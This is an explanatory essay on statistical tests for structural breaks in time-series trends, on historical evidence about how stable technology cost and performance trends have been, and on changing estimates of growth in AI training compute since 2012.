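The search for a break should leave out both ends of the data. Near either end, one of the two fitted lines has very few observations, and a line through two points fits them perfectly whatever they are. In *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021), the user sets the minimum share of the data that must lie between a break and either end. Boldea and Hall say the usual choice is 15%. With five years of evenly spaced data, the test then cannot find a break in the latest nine months. Some tests search up to the ends, but Casini and Perron report that these tests usually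 perform poorly on series of realistic length.

### Several breaks

A test for one break can miss two breaks that partly cancel, as when growth speeds up for a few years and then returns to its old rate. In 1998, the economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the standard method for finding several breaks. It fits a separate line to each segment between breaks and chooses the break dates with the lowest total squared error. There are many possible sets of dates, but a series of n points has only n(n + 1)/2 possible segments, or 91 for 13 points. A computer can calculate each segment's error once and then find the best combination.

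To decide how many breaks there are, the forecaster first tests for any break. If she finds one, she tests for a second, and so on, usually up to five. Boldea and Hall recommend a 1% significance level for each of five tests, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% or less. Casini and Perron warn that this sequence sometimes stops too early, so they suggest starting with a "double maximum" test, which calculates a statistic for each number of breaks from one to five, weights the statistics, and uses the largest.

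A common shortcut is to find the strongest break, split the data there and search each part separately. Casini and Perron cite a 2017 result that this method can give the wrong break dates when the breaks are in a linear trend. That is a good reason for trend forecasters to search for all the dates together.

The forecaster can also choose the number of breaks with an information criterion, which includes a penalty for each parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is n × ln(RSS/n) plus ln n for each parameter, and the Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds 2 per parameter instead. In the 13-point series, the best split reduces the first term by 19.1. If we count the break date as a parameter, two lines need three more parameters than one, and these add 7.7 to the BIC and 6 to the AIC. Lower values are better, so both criteria favour the break.

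On short series, AIC and BIC would often select a break that isn't there. With 13 points, independent normal errors and no break, AIC would select a break at any given date about 13% of the time, and BIC about 7% of the time. Searching over eight dates makes false alarms more likely. Boldea and Hall describe a modified BIC in which the penalty for a break date is three times the penalty for a coefficient, which reduces BIC's false-alarm rate at a given date from 7% to about 1%. They are surprised that researchers don't use it more often, since it did better than sequential tests in simulations with correlated errors.

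### Watching for breaks as data arrive

A CUSUM ("cumulative sum") test uses a running total instead of fitting two lines. To look for a change in growth, the forecaster adds up how far each year's growth was above or below the overall average. The total stays near zero if growth is stable, but falls and then recovers if growth was low at first and high later. In the 13-point series, average growth is 1.33 a year, and the running total falls to −3.3 in year 7 before returning to zero in year 12.

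Cai and Zhou (2026), in *Recursive Multiple Change Point Detection of Nonstationary Time Series*, use this statistic on data whose noise may be correlated and may change over time. To find out how large the statistic could get by chance, they take differences between neighbouring stretches of data, which cancels a constant level and leaves mostly noise. They multiply these differences by random numbers, recalculate the statistic and repeat this many times.

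When the method finds a break, it splits the series and tests each part at a stricter significance level. If the overall level is 5% and the break comes after 60 of 100 observations, it tests the first part at 3% and the second at 2%. The method tests for jumps in an average, so a forecaster would have to apply it to growth rates instead of the trend itself. It also needs far more observations than most AI series have.

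CUSUM tests can miss large breaks. Casini and Perron explain that tests which do not model the break explicitly can lose power as the break grows. Such tests typically estimate the noise as if nothing had changed, so a large break raises the noise estimate.

Repeating a test whenever new data arrive will also produce a false alarm sooner or later. Real-time monitoring methods use stricter thresholds to keep the chance of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period at, say, 5%, but this makes detection slower. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, tested for faster warming in 432 overlapping periods, each a month longer than the last. In one leading dataset, acceleration was statistically significant from March 2016 onwards when each test was judged separately. After a correction for repeated testing, it first became significant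 in the period ending in September 2023.

Andrews proposed another test in 2003, for breaks so recent that too few observations follow them to fit a new line. The forecaster measures how far the latest m observations are from the old trend, then compares this distance with the same measure for every earlier run of m observations.

Suppose she tries a simple version on the 13-point series in year 10. A line fitted to years 0–8 has a total squared error of 6.2 on the next two observations, compared with 0.5 for every earlier pair. But there are only eight earlier pairs, so even if nothing had changed, the latest of the nine pairs would have the largest error about one time in nine. To get this probability down to 5%, she would need at least 19 earlier pairs.

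### Trends with persistent errors

Most of these tests are less reliable if errors persist from one period to the next. In the extreme case, called a unit root, every surprise has a permanent effect. Suppose sales grow by 10% a year on average, but a good or bad year permanently changes the level of sales. Sales will wander away from any single trend line, and two lines may fit much better than one even though average growth never changed. Perron showed in 1989 that unit roots and breaks are easy to confuse.

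Pierre Perron and Tomoyoshi Yabu developed a test for a change in trend that works whether or not the errors are permanent. The forecaster first estimates what fraction of one period's error carries over to the next. If the estimate is within 1/√n of 1, where n is the number of observations, she treats it as exactly 1. With 25 observations, any estimate above 0.8 counts as 1. She then uses the resulting value to remove the correlation between successive errors before testing for a break. Casini and Perron report that the test has more power overall than its main rivals.

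Less persistent errors also cause false alarms if the forecaster ignores the persistence. Vera-Valdés simulated errors like those in the temperature data and found that the critical value for a test of acceleration at the 5% level was 2.5 to 2.6, instead of the usual 1.96. Some versions of the Chow test allow for correlated errors, but they may not suit data with a trend. *An Asymptotically F-Distributed Chow Test in the Presence of Heteroscedasticity and Autocorrelation* (2019) presents one for a known break date and notes that part of it would need redesigning if the data had a linear trend.

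The amount of noise can also change over time, in which case Boldea and Hall recommend a bootstrap. The forecaster fits one line to all the data, multiplies each error by a random number such as +1 or −1, and adds the results back to the line. She then calculates the sup-F statistic for this artificial series, which has no break. She repeats this 400 to 1,000 times and sets her critical value at the level that only 5% of the artificial series exceeded.

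Multiplying each error by a random +1 or −1 preserves its size, so noisy periods stay noisy. *Bootstrapping Structural Change Tests* (2018) shows that the resulting sup-F tests are valid in long series when the errors' variance changes. But the random signs destroy any correlation between neighbouring errors. Boldea and Hall say nobody has yet proved that a bootstrap works when there are several breaks and the errors are correlated.

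### Short series and recent breaks

The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a break that really happened. Short series give little power, especially if the break is recent. Suppose the forecaster runs the sup-F test on the 13-point series each year as new data arrive, and corrects for the number of dates she searches but not for repeating the test:

| Latest year of data | Dates searched | Largest F | Corrected p-value |
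|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 5.0 | 0.27 |
| 11 | 7 | 7.6 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 8 | 15.1 | 0.01 |

She first rejects the single line in year 12, four years after growth doubled. The backtest had already led the other forecaster to change methods for that year's forecast. (The correction is strict, so a better one might have given her the result a year earlier.)

We can calculate power exactly in a simpler case. Take the forecaster from the previous section who had 16 years of data from before a change, in a series whose yearly growth had a standard deviation of 0.2 doublings. Even if she knows the date of the change and the amount of noise, a test at the 5% level has the following power:

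| Years since the change | Growth changed by 0.1 doublings | Growth changed by 0.3 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 31% |
| 2 | 10% | 52% |
| 4 | 15% | 77% |
| 8 | 21% | 93% |

If growth fell from one doubling a year to 0.7, the level after eight years would be lower by a factor of more than five. After two years, the forecaster would have only about an even chance of detecting this change. If growth changed by 0.1 doublings a year, her chance of detecting it would never rise above 52%, however long she waited, because 16 years of data are not enough to estimate the old growth rate precisely.

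The test has even less power when the forecaster doesn't know the date of the break. Measuring more often also can't make up for a short history if the same surprises affect the extra observations. Monthly sales figures, for example, may all reflect the same good year.

### A smooth curve can look like a break

If growth increases a little every year and never changes suddenly, two lines will fit the data better than one because the second line can be steeper. Vera-Valdés proves that if such a trend continues, the probability that a sup-F test rejects the single line approaches one as the series gets longer. The test will also produce a break date, even though there was no sudden change on that date.

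To see why, let ρ be the share of the single line's squared error that disappears when we use two lines. The F statistic for straight lines can then be written as

F = ((n − 4)/2) × ρ/(1 − ρ)

If the true trend is straight, the second line can fit only noise. The share of the error it removes shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so F does not keep growing as n grows. If the trend is curved, each part of it is closer to a straight line than the whole is. Splitting it at any date the test allows then removes at least some fixed share of the error, so F grows roughly in proportion to n.

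When the trend is quadratic, a split removes a large share of the squared error. The total squared error of the best line through a quadratic curve is proportional to the fifth power of the length of the interval. Fitting a separate line to each half therefore leaves 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1/16, of the error, so the share removed, ρ, is 15/16. Even a split after the first 15% of the data removes 56% of the error. If noise were negligible, the split in the middle would give F = 150 with 24 observations.

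The theorem applies to long series, and a test on a short one may not detect a slight curve. The theorem also covers only trends that accelerate in certain ways, but the same argument applies to their mirror images, in which growth keeps slowing, because turning a series upside down doesn't change any squared errors.

A real break can also look like a smooth curve. The 13-point series has a break by construction, but a quadratic curve fits it well too:

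| Model | Squared error | BIC | Forecast for year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 13.0 | 5.2 | 24.7 |
| Two lines (split after year 6) | 3.0 | −6.3 | 31.6 |
| Quadratic curve | 4.1 | −7.4 | 36.8 |

The quadratic has a slightly better BIC than the two lines because it needs no break date and has one fewer coefficient. The forecaster can safely reject the single line, but she has little reason to prefer either alternative, even though the choice affects her forecast. If the growth rate since year 8 continues, the underlying trend will reach 32 in year 20, which is much closer to the forecast from two lines.

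Vera-Valdés recommends testing for curvature directly instead of looking for a break. After allowing for El Niño and solar variation, he found significant acceleration in all five major temperature datasets over 1970–2025. But even with 56 years of monthly data, he could not tell which curve was right. One curve implied warming of 1.96 to 2.16 °C by 2050 and another implied 2.18 to 2.38 °C, but their uncertainty ranges overlapped at every date.

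### Tests on record-breaking models

Frontier series cause a further problem because they include only the models that set a record. Suppose the underlying trend in a capability score rises by one point a year, and developers release a model every quarter. If one model happens to score one point above the trend, models on the trend will take a year to match its score. The frontier series therefore has a gap after every lucky result. The size of the errors around its trend depends on which models came before, so the errors are not independent.

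The number of releases also affects the frontier. If scores vary normally around a trend, the best of 10 models will be about 1.54 standard deviations above the trend on average, and the best of 40 about 2.16. So if developers go from releasing 10 models a year to releasing 40, the frontier will rise by an extra 0.6 standard deviations even if the typical model improves no faster. Someone running a break test could easily mistake this extra rise for an acceleration.

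Slowdowns are hard to see for a different reason. If progress stopped completely, the frontier series would gain no new points, apart from the occasional lucky result, rather than go flat. A break test on that series can't use the models that failed to set a record, so the forecaster should look at all the releases, or at least at how long it has been since the last record.

Critical values for frontier series should account for this selection, which ordinary tables ignore. A forecaster can simulate all the releases from a single stable trend many times, each time keeping only the records and calculating their sup-F statistic. The results show how large the statistic gets when the trend hasn't changed, though they depend on what the forecaster assumes about the noise and the number of releases.

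### How quickly could we detect faster AI progress?

Ho and colleagues used simulations to test whether their capability scores could reveal a sudden acceleration in AI progress. They generated artificial models and benchmarks, with scores that rose at a steady rate until a set date and then two, four or eight times as fast. They estimated the models' capabilities from the benchmark results alone and fitted two connected lines, mainly to the frontier models. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the second line's slope to the first's exceeded a chosen threshold.

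With moderate noise, the tests detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months if all models accelerated. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, the tests detected larger accelerations hardly any faster.

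In simulations with no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the amount of noise and the period observed. Ho and colleagues therefore suggest using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

The false alarms probably arise partly because the rule compares two slopes without allowing for the uncertainty in either. In one of their example settings, capability rises by 0.35 a year, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, and developers release 60 models a year. The slope of a line fitted to 12 consecutive models then has a standard error of about 0.25 a year. Even if we knew the true capabilities, capability would appear to rise at least twice as fast as the trend in about 8% of 12-model stretches. Searching for the best break date makes a false alarm more likely because it examines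 many stretches.

The quick detections are less impressive than they sound, because an alarm that goes off easily will also go off soon after a real acceleration. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their rule was fairly ad hoc and suggest that sequential testing methods might do better. A stricter rule would give fewer false alarms but would probably need more than two or three months of data.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has recently accelerated, and then the method reports an acceleration. Even if the method never misses a real one, a false-alarm rate of 38% means that her probability should rise only to 23%. With the lowest rate, 14%, it should rise to 44%. So an alarm is a good reason to look for other evidence, such as a new training method or a jump in spending, but it isn't enough to abandon the old trend. (Their rule has also been tried on real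 AI data, where the case for a change in 2024 needs separate treatment.)

### What a test result says about the forecast

Forecasters often treat a trend as stable after finding no significant break, which is reasonable only if the test would probably have detected a break that mattered. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that growth changed by 0.1 doublings four years ago. The test in the earlier example had 15% power to detect such a change, so if it finds nothing, she should still put the chance at 47%. For a change of 0.3 doublings eight years ago, the power was 93%, so the same result should lower a 50% chance to about 7%.

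A forecaster should decide what size of change would alter her forecast and calculate the test's power to detect it. A confidence interval for the change in growth is often more useful than a p-value. If the interval runs from a large slowdown to a large acceleration, the data have not shown that the trend is stable.

If she does find a break, she still doesn't know how long the new trend will last, because one past break is too little data to estimate reliably how often breaks happen. If there has been one break in 12 years and breaks are equally likely at any time, a standard 95% interval for the chance that the new trend will last another five years runs from 10% to 99%.

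## How often technology trends have held

A forecaster whose series has had one break in 12 years can't tell from that series alone how often breaks happen. She could get a better estimate by looking at many similar series. Insurers do this with drivers. Ten years without an accident reveal little about one driver's chances of crashing next year, but an insurer with the records of thousands of drivers knows roughly how often similar drivers crash.

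One can argue that a technology will probably keep improving at roughly its old rate because most technologies of its kind have done so. These comparable cases are called a reference class, and the argument assumes that the new technology belongs in it. Norton, who thinks that inductions rest on local facts, would ask whether technologies are like samples of a chemical element, which share a melting point, or like different kinds of wax, which don't.

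### Backtests on 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, explicitly assume that the costs of all technologies follow the same kind of process, with different parameters for each technology. They collected yearly inflation-adjusted unit costs for 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium, solar panels and beer. Each series covered 10 to 39 years.

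"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" compared six formulas. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. Goddard's law uses annual production instead. The other three are a lagged version of Wright's law and two combinations of these laws.

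Nagy and colleagues backtested each formula at many horizons, using expanding windows and measuring errors on a log scale. Errors grew with the horizon at similar rates for all but one formula, which combined Moore's and Wright's laws. It fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The difference between them at long horizons was borderline statistically significant. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between formulas. Wright's law had an advantage because it predicts the cost at a given level of production, so its score leaves out the errors a forecaster would make in predicting production.

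The two laws nearly tie because, as Devendra Sahal suggested in 1979, they give the same forecasts when cumulative production grows exponentially and cost falls exponentially. For example, if cumulative production grows by 40% a year and cost falls by 10%, Wright's law fits perfectly, with each doubling of cumulative production cutting cost by about 20%. If the growth of cumulative production later slows to 10% a year, Wright's law predicts that cost will fall by only 3% a year, while Moore's law still predicts 10%. After ten years, cost would be 74% of its starting value under Wright's law and 35% under Moore's.

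Production grew roughly exponentially for almost every technology in the database, so the backtest could hardly distinguish the two laws. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that to distinguish them, they would need more cases in which production did not grow exponentially.

### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, wanted to predict the size of the errors as well as the costs. They replaced the fixed trend line with a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of cost,

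y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

where μ is the average yearly change and n is random noise with standard deviation K. A surprise in one year permanently changes the level of costs, as with the unit roots in the previous section. To forecast h years ahead, the forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and adds h times this estimate to the latest value.

Her forecast can go wrong in two ways. The surprises over the next h years add up, and if they are independent their total has variance hK². She may also have estimated μ wrongly. The variance of that estimate is K²/m, and multiplying it by h to make the forecast multiplies the variance by h². So the expected squared error is

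K² × (h + h²/m)

In practice she has to estimate K from the same m changes, and this multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of her estimated K², by (m − 1)/(m − 3). The table gives the resulting root mean square error as a multiple of the estimated K:

| Horizon | 5 yearly changes | 16 yearly changes | 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 years | 4.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
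| 10 years | 7.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 20 years | 14.1 | 7.2 | 5.9 |

A short record therefore harms long forecasts most. With only five yearly changes on record, the typical error ten years ahead is about twice as large as with 33.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies by making 6,391 forecasts, each based on five yearly changes and reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon about as predicted, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as the formula implied. To explain the larger errors, they allowed a fraction θ of each year's surprise to carry over to the next year. With θ = 0.63, the revised formula matched the errors at nearly all horizons.

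They chose that value to fit the errors, though, so this part of the agreement is less impressive than a correct prediction would have been. When they estimated θ from the cost series themselves, they got about 0.25, which was statistically inconsistent with the errors. Perhaps the series were too short to estimate θ well, or some of the trends changed and the larger θ makes up for it. Still, one value worked for many horizons, which is encouraging.

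The effect of using longer records is better evidence that the trends were stable. Forecast errors kept falling as Farmer and Lafond increased the record length, m, to 16, roughly as they would if the parameters never changed. If rates of improvement had changed often, older data would eventually have made the forecasts worse. They say their data contain several clear structural breaks, but that these were not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasts. At horizons beyond 11 years, there was some evidence that progress was slower than predicted.

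### A forecast interval for solar panels

Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Over the previous 33 years, the logarithm of their cost had fallen by an average of 0.10 a year, with K = 0.15. The central forecast for 2023 is therefore 0.82 × e^(−1), or $0.30.

If surprises don't carry over, the variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/33) = 0.293. The standard deviation is 0.54, which gives a 95% interval of $0.10 to $0.87. Allowing for carry-over, the variance becomes

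K² × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (h + h²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

With θ = 0.63 this is 0.529. The standard deviation rises to 0.73, and the interval widens to between $0.07 and $1.26.

We can now check this forecast. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the 2023 module cost at $260 per kilowatt in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 per watt in 2013 dollars. The central forecast was about 30% too high, a small error for a forecast made ten years ahead. But the top of the wider interval is 17 times the bottom, so it is unsurprising that the actual cost fell inside it.

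Other researchers have retested these methods. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that Meng and colleagues found in 2021 that energy cost forecasts based on Wright's law had been more accurate than experts' forecasts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares Moore's and Wright's laws and finds that their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size, so averaging the two forecasts would do little to reduce the error.

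### How common are sudden jumps?

The research group AI Impacts looked for trends that broke. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it expanded until 2020, it measured each jump by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a record had been rising by 2 metres a year, and three years after the last record a new one beats it by 100 metres. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 50 years, so it counts as a discontinuity of 47 years.

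AI Impacts counted discontinuities of at least 10 years and called those of at least 100 years large. It called a discontinuity robust if a researcher judged that the earlier trend was clear and the new point was well outside any plausible continuation of it. It examined 38 trends:

| | All | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

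Ten events caused the 14 large and robust discontinuities. They include the first nuclear weapons, which were thousands of times as powerful per kilogram as earlier explosives, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable.

AI Impacts found a large and robust discontinuity in 12 of the 38 trends (32%), but the share among all technology trends is probably lower because of how it selected cases. It started from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have progressed suddenly, some of them submitted for a reward. It then chose measures that seemed likely to contain jumps and had usable data. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* says the cases are probably "heavily skewed" towards large discontinuities and treats the figures as a loose upper bound.

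The figures also depend on how far back the records go. Some of the trends span thousands of years, and the average trend had about one large and robust discontinuity per thousand years. At that rate, the chance of one in the next decade would be about 1%.

This is less reassuring for a fast-growing series, because AI Impacts measured jumps in years of progress. A sudden doubling is 139 years of progress for a technology that improves by 0.5% a year, but only two years for one that improves by 40% a year, which is too few to count. At 40% a year, a jump would have to be a factor of 29 to count as even a ten-year discontinuity. A forecaster could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten about such a series without AI Impacts recording any discontinuity.

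AI Impacts also did not count sudden slowdowns. After the Egyptians built their tallest pyramid, nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years, but the study includes the pyramids because of the jump in height before this slowdown.

### Jumps in level and changes in slope

Forecasts from the old trend stay wrong by the same factor after a jump in level, but their errors keep growing after a change in slope. If yearly growth rises from 40% to 80%, for example, the forecasts are too low by a factor of about 1.3 after one year and about 12 after ten.

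The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, was an extreme jump in ship size. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and apparently nobody built a larger one for forty years. By contrast, land speed records changed mainly in their rate of growth. Around the time jet-propelled cars arrived, the rate rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year, but no record was more than ten years ahead of the linear trend across all records.

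Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found relatively sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of these, at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. The first point on a steeper trend can look like a jump. For example, the highest known temperature for superconductivity jumped in 1987, and the average rate of progress rose from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year. Grace suggests that a discontinuity is a reason to expect further fast progress, but she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Because AI Impacts chose the trends for their jumps, 15 out of 38 is probably also higher than the share for technologies in general.

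Whether a trend appears to jump can depend on the curve the researcher expects it to follow. AI Impacts normally assumed linear or exponential growth, and by that measure the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early. But the size of British warships had been growing along a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever faster and becomes infinite at a fixed date. Compared with that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

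Some jumps were also predictable from other trends. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly that far without stopping. When they could, in 1919, they were already about four times as fast as the best ships. A forecaster could not have predicted this jump from past crossing times alone, but could have seen it coming by following the range and speed of aircraft.

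### Which trends belong together?

Farmer and Lafond's evidence may overstate how stable trends are because of how they selected technologies. They started with 66 and dropped 13 whose improvement over the whole record was not statistically significant at the 10% level. A forecaster in the past could not have applied that test, because she did not have the later data.

Suppose the logarithm of a technology's cost falls by 0.10 a year for ten years and then stays flat for twenty, with the same yearly noise as solar modules. A typical series like this shows a significant improvement after ten years (p ≈ 0.03) but not after thirty (p ≈ 0.13). Selecting only technologies with significant improvement would therefore remove the kind of broken trend that a forecaster should worry about.

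Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies, explaining that they were interested only in improving ones. They repeated their analysis many times with a random half of the remaining technologies and got similar results. This shows that a few unusual technologies were not responsible for the results, but it doesn't show what the results would have been with the 13 included.

Nagy and colleagues had a similar problem because they required at least ten years of data without gaps, so they could not include a product that people abandoned after six years. They argue that using many independent datasets makes biases more likely to be random than systematic. That is a good argument about measurement errors, but leaving out failed products would bias all the results in the same direction.

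The choice of reference class can matter a great deal, even within one study. AI Impacts found discontinuities in 13 of the 16 trends about features of products, such as the size of ships, but in only 7 of the other 22. Someone forecasting a new product feature could start from 81%, 32%, or the overall figure of 53%. All these figures include discontinuities that weren't robust and are subject to the same selection bias.

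Forecasters of AI progress must decide whether their series are comparable to any of these. A series that triples every year changes by 1.10 a year in natural logarithms, while the fastest of Farmer and Lafond's technologies, DNA sequencing, changed by 0.84. Faster technologies also tended to be noisier, so forecasters should expect larger errors even if the same formula applies.

Cost trends may also behave differently from performance trends. Nagy and colleagues used cost because it let them compare very different products, although they recognised that a modern transistor is not the same product as an early one. They argue that such a crude measure should make forecasting harder, which makes the regularities they found more surprising. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show that performance will follow the same pattern. AI Impacts did study performance and found smooth progress in some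 cases, including the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018.

A total cost can depart from its trend even when each of its parts stays on its own trend. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that the cost of wind turbines had fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, while the other costs of building a wind farm had not fallen. If turbines and other costs each made up half of the total at the start, the total would fall by 2% a year at first but by only 1.2% a year after two decades. They therefore expect wind costs to fall more slowly in future. They expect solar costs, whose main parts have all been falling, to keep declining roughly exponentially.

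Solar power cannot keep expanding at its current rate, however. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036 if it did. Once growth slows, Moore's and Wright's laws will begin to give different cost forecasts. For 2050, Moore's law gives a median solar cost of $8 per megawatt-hour, while Wright's law gives $12 to $15 in plausible scenarios. The backtests are little help in choosing between them, because production kept growing exponentially in almost all the past cases.

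## Trend changes in AI training compute and data

The computing power used to train AI models has grown faster than any of the technologies in those studies. Researchers have estimated its growth rate several times since 2018, and we can check the forecast each estimate implied against later models.

### A doubling every 3.4 months

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Its chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, runs from a 2012 image classifier to a 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself. The trend describes unusually large training runs, because OpenAI chose systems that were fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and were documented in enough detail for an estimate.

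OpenAI counted the operations that a model's design required when it could. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of their full speed. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.) OpenAI aimed to be correct within a factor of two or three. That is accurate enough here, because the doubling time would still be between 3.1 and 3.7 months if the 300,000-fold increase were wrong by a factor of three.

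OpenAI warned that past trends could not show how long growth in training compute would last, but thought it would be a mistake to predict confidently that it would end soon. The largest training runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware.

A forecaster who extended the trend from AlphaGo Zero, which used about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, would have expected 27 doublings between October 2017 and July 2025, and so a training run of 2.6 × 10^31 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and was the largest known run. The forecast would have been about 50,000 times too high.

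Part of this error comes from starting at AlphaGo Zero, which used far more compute than other systems of its time. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) used a lower trend line with the same doubling time. Their line reached about a million petaflop/s-days at the end of 2021. Extending it to July 2025 gives 5 × 10^29 FLOP, which is still a thousand times too high.

The growth rate depends heavily on where we start and stop:

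| From | To | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (September 2012) | AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | 300,000-fold | 3.4 months |
| AlphaGo Zero | GPT-3 (May 2020) | 2.1-fold | 29 months |
| GPT-3 | Grok 4 (July 2025) | 1,600-fold | 5.8 months |
| AlexNet | Grok 4 | Billion-fold | 5.1 months |

AlphaGo Zero makes growth in training compute look extremely fast before 2017 and almost absent for the next few years. Over the whole period, compute grew about fivefold a year.

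A backtest in 2018 could have covered only about five years, all with fast growth. OpenAI later added older systems to its analysis and found that compute had doubled only about every two years from 1959 to 2012. A forecaster who knew this had evidence that the growth rate could change, but from only one example.

### Three eras

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 notable systems from 1952 onwards and described their growth with three trends:

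| Period | Systems | Doubling time (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | All | 21 months (17 to 29) |
| 2010–2022 | Regular-scale | 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0) |
| Late 2015–2022 | Large-scale | 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1) |

They chose 2010 as the start of this era based on the history of the field, not a statistical test for trend breaks. By then, researchers commonly trained large models on graphics chips, and several deep neural networks were already highly competitive. Many histories instead start the era in 2012, with AlexNet. The choice barely changes the doubling time, which is 5.6 months with a 2010 start and 5.7 months with a 2012 start.

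The third trend is more doubtful. Sevilla and colleagues first decided by eye which systems looked unusually large, then found a rule that selected them. A system counted as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems published within two years of it. Lowering this threshold to 0.6 or 0.54 changed the doubling time only from 10.3 months to 10.7 or 11.6.

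This check shows that the growth rate is not very sensitive to the threshold, but it doesn't show that there are two kinds of system. In a normal distribution, about 22% of cases lie more than 0.76 standard deviations above the average, so we would expect 19 of the 83 systems since 2016 to pass the threshold even if they all belonged to one group, and 20 did. At the lowest threshold, 32 passed where we would expect 24, so there may be some clustering. Sevilla and colleagues say that other interpretations are possible.

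They preferred separate trends for two reasons. Large companies had started to spend far more on a few flagship projects than earlier trends would have suggested, and a single trend had predicted badly after 2017. Between AlexNet and the end of 2017, compute across all systems in their data doubled every 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure. Growth then slowed to a doubling every 4.5 months for all systems and every 8.7 months for the large ones.

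The large-scale trend stood at about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in February 2022. Doubling every 9.9 months, it would have reached only 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP by July 2025. Grok 4 used 35 times as much. Even with the fastest growth in the 95% interval, the forecast would have been about 16 times too low. The interval does not account for a possible change in the growth rate.

Sevilla and colleagues suggested that the slower growth might be noise. They also listed possible causes, including a chip shortage, the difficulty of building large computing clusters, limited budgets and undisclosed models. A forecaster who thought the chip shortage was the main cause should have expected growth to recover when the shortage ended, whereas one who blamed budgets had less reason to expect a recovery then.

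### Four to five times a year

By 2024, Epoch AI had 333 compute estimates for notable models, compared with 98 two years earlier. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommended summarising recent growth as a factor of 4 to 5 a year, although different groups of models gave quite different rates:

| Models | Period (to May 2024) | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models | From 2010 | 4.1-fold |
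| Ten largest at any time | From 2010 | 5.3-fold |
| Ten largest at any time | From 2018 | 4.2-fold |
| Notable language models | From June 2017 | 9.5-fold |
| Ten largest language models | From mid-2020 | 5.0-fold |

Language models grew fastest because they started small and caught up with the largest systems of other kinds. Someone who knew this in 2019 could have expected their growth to slow once they caught up, because they could then grow only as fast as the frontier. A log-linear fit to language models alone would not have predicted this slowdown.

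The estimated growth rate also depends on how a frontier model is defined. If Epoch AI had kept its 2022 threshold of 0.76 standard deviations, it would have found growth of 3.7-fold a year since 2010 instead of 5.3-fold. Over ten years, that difference compounds to a factor of 36.

Epoch AI looked for breaks by comparing a single log-linear trend with trends that could change slope or jump. For notable models as a group, no alternative was robustly better than the single trend. For the ten largest models, excluding two AlphaGo programs, allowing the growth rate to change reduced the BIC from 222 to 202 (lower is better). The best estimate of the break date was January 2018, with an uncertainty range from October 2016 to August 2019. Estimated growth after the break ranged from 3.3-fold to 4.8-fold a year, depending on whether the analysis included the AlphaGo programs and allowed a jump.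 Over five years, the totals implied by those two rates differ by a factor of six.

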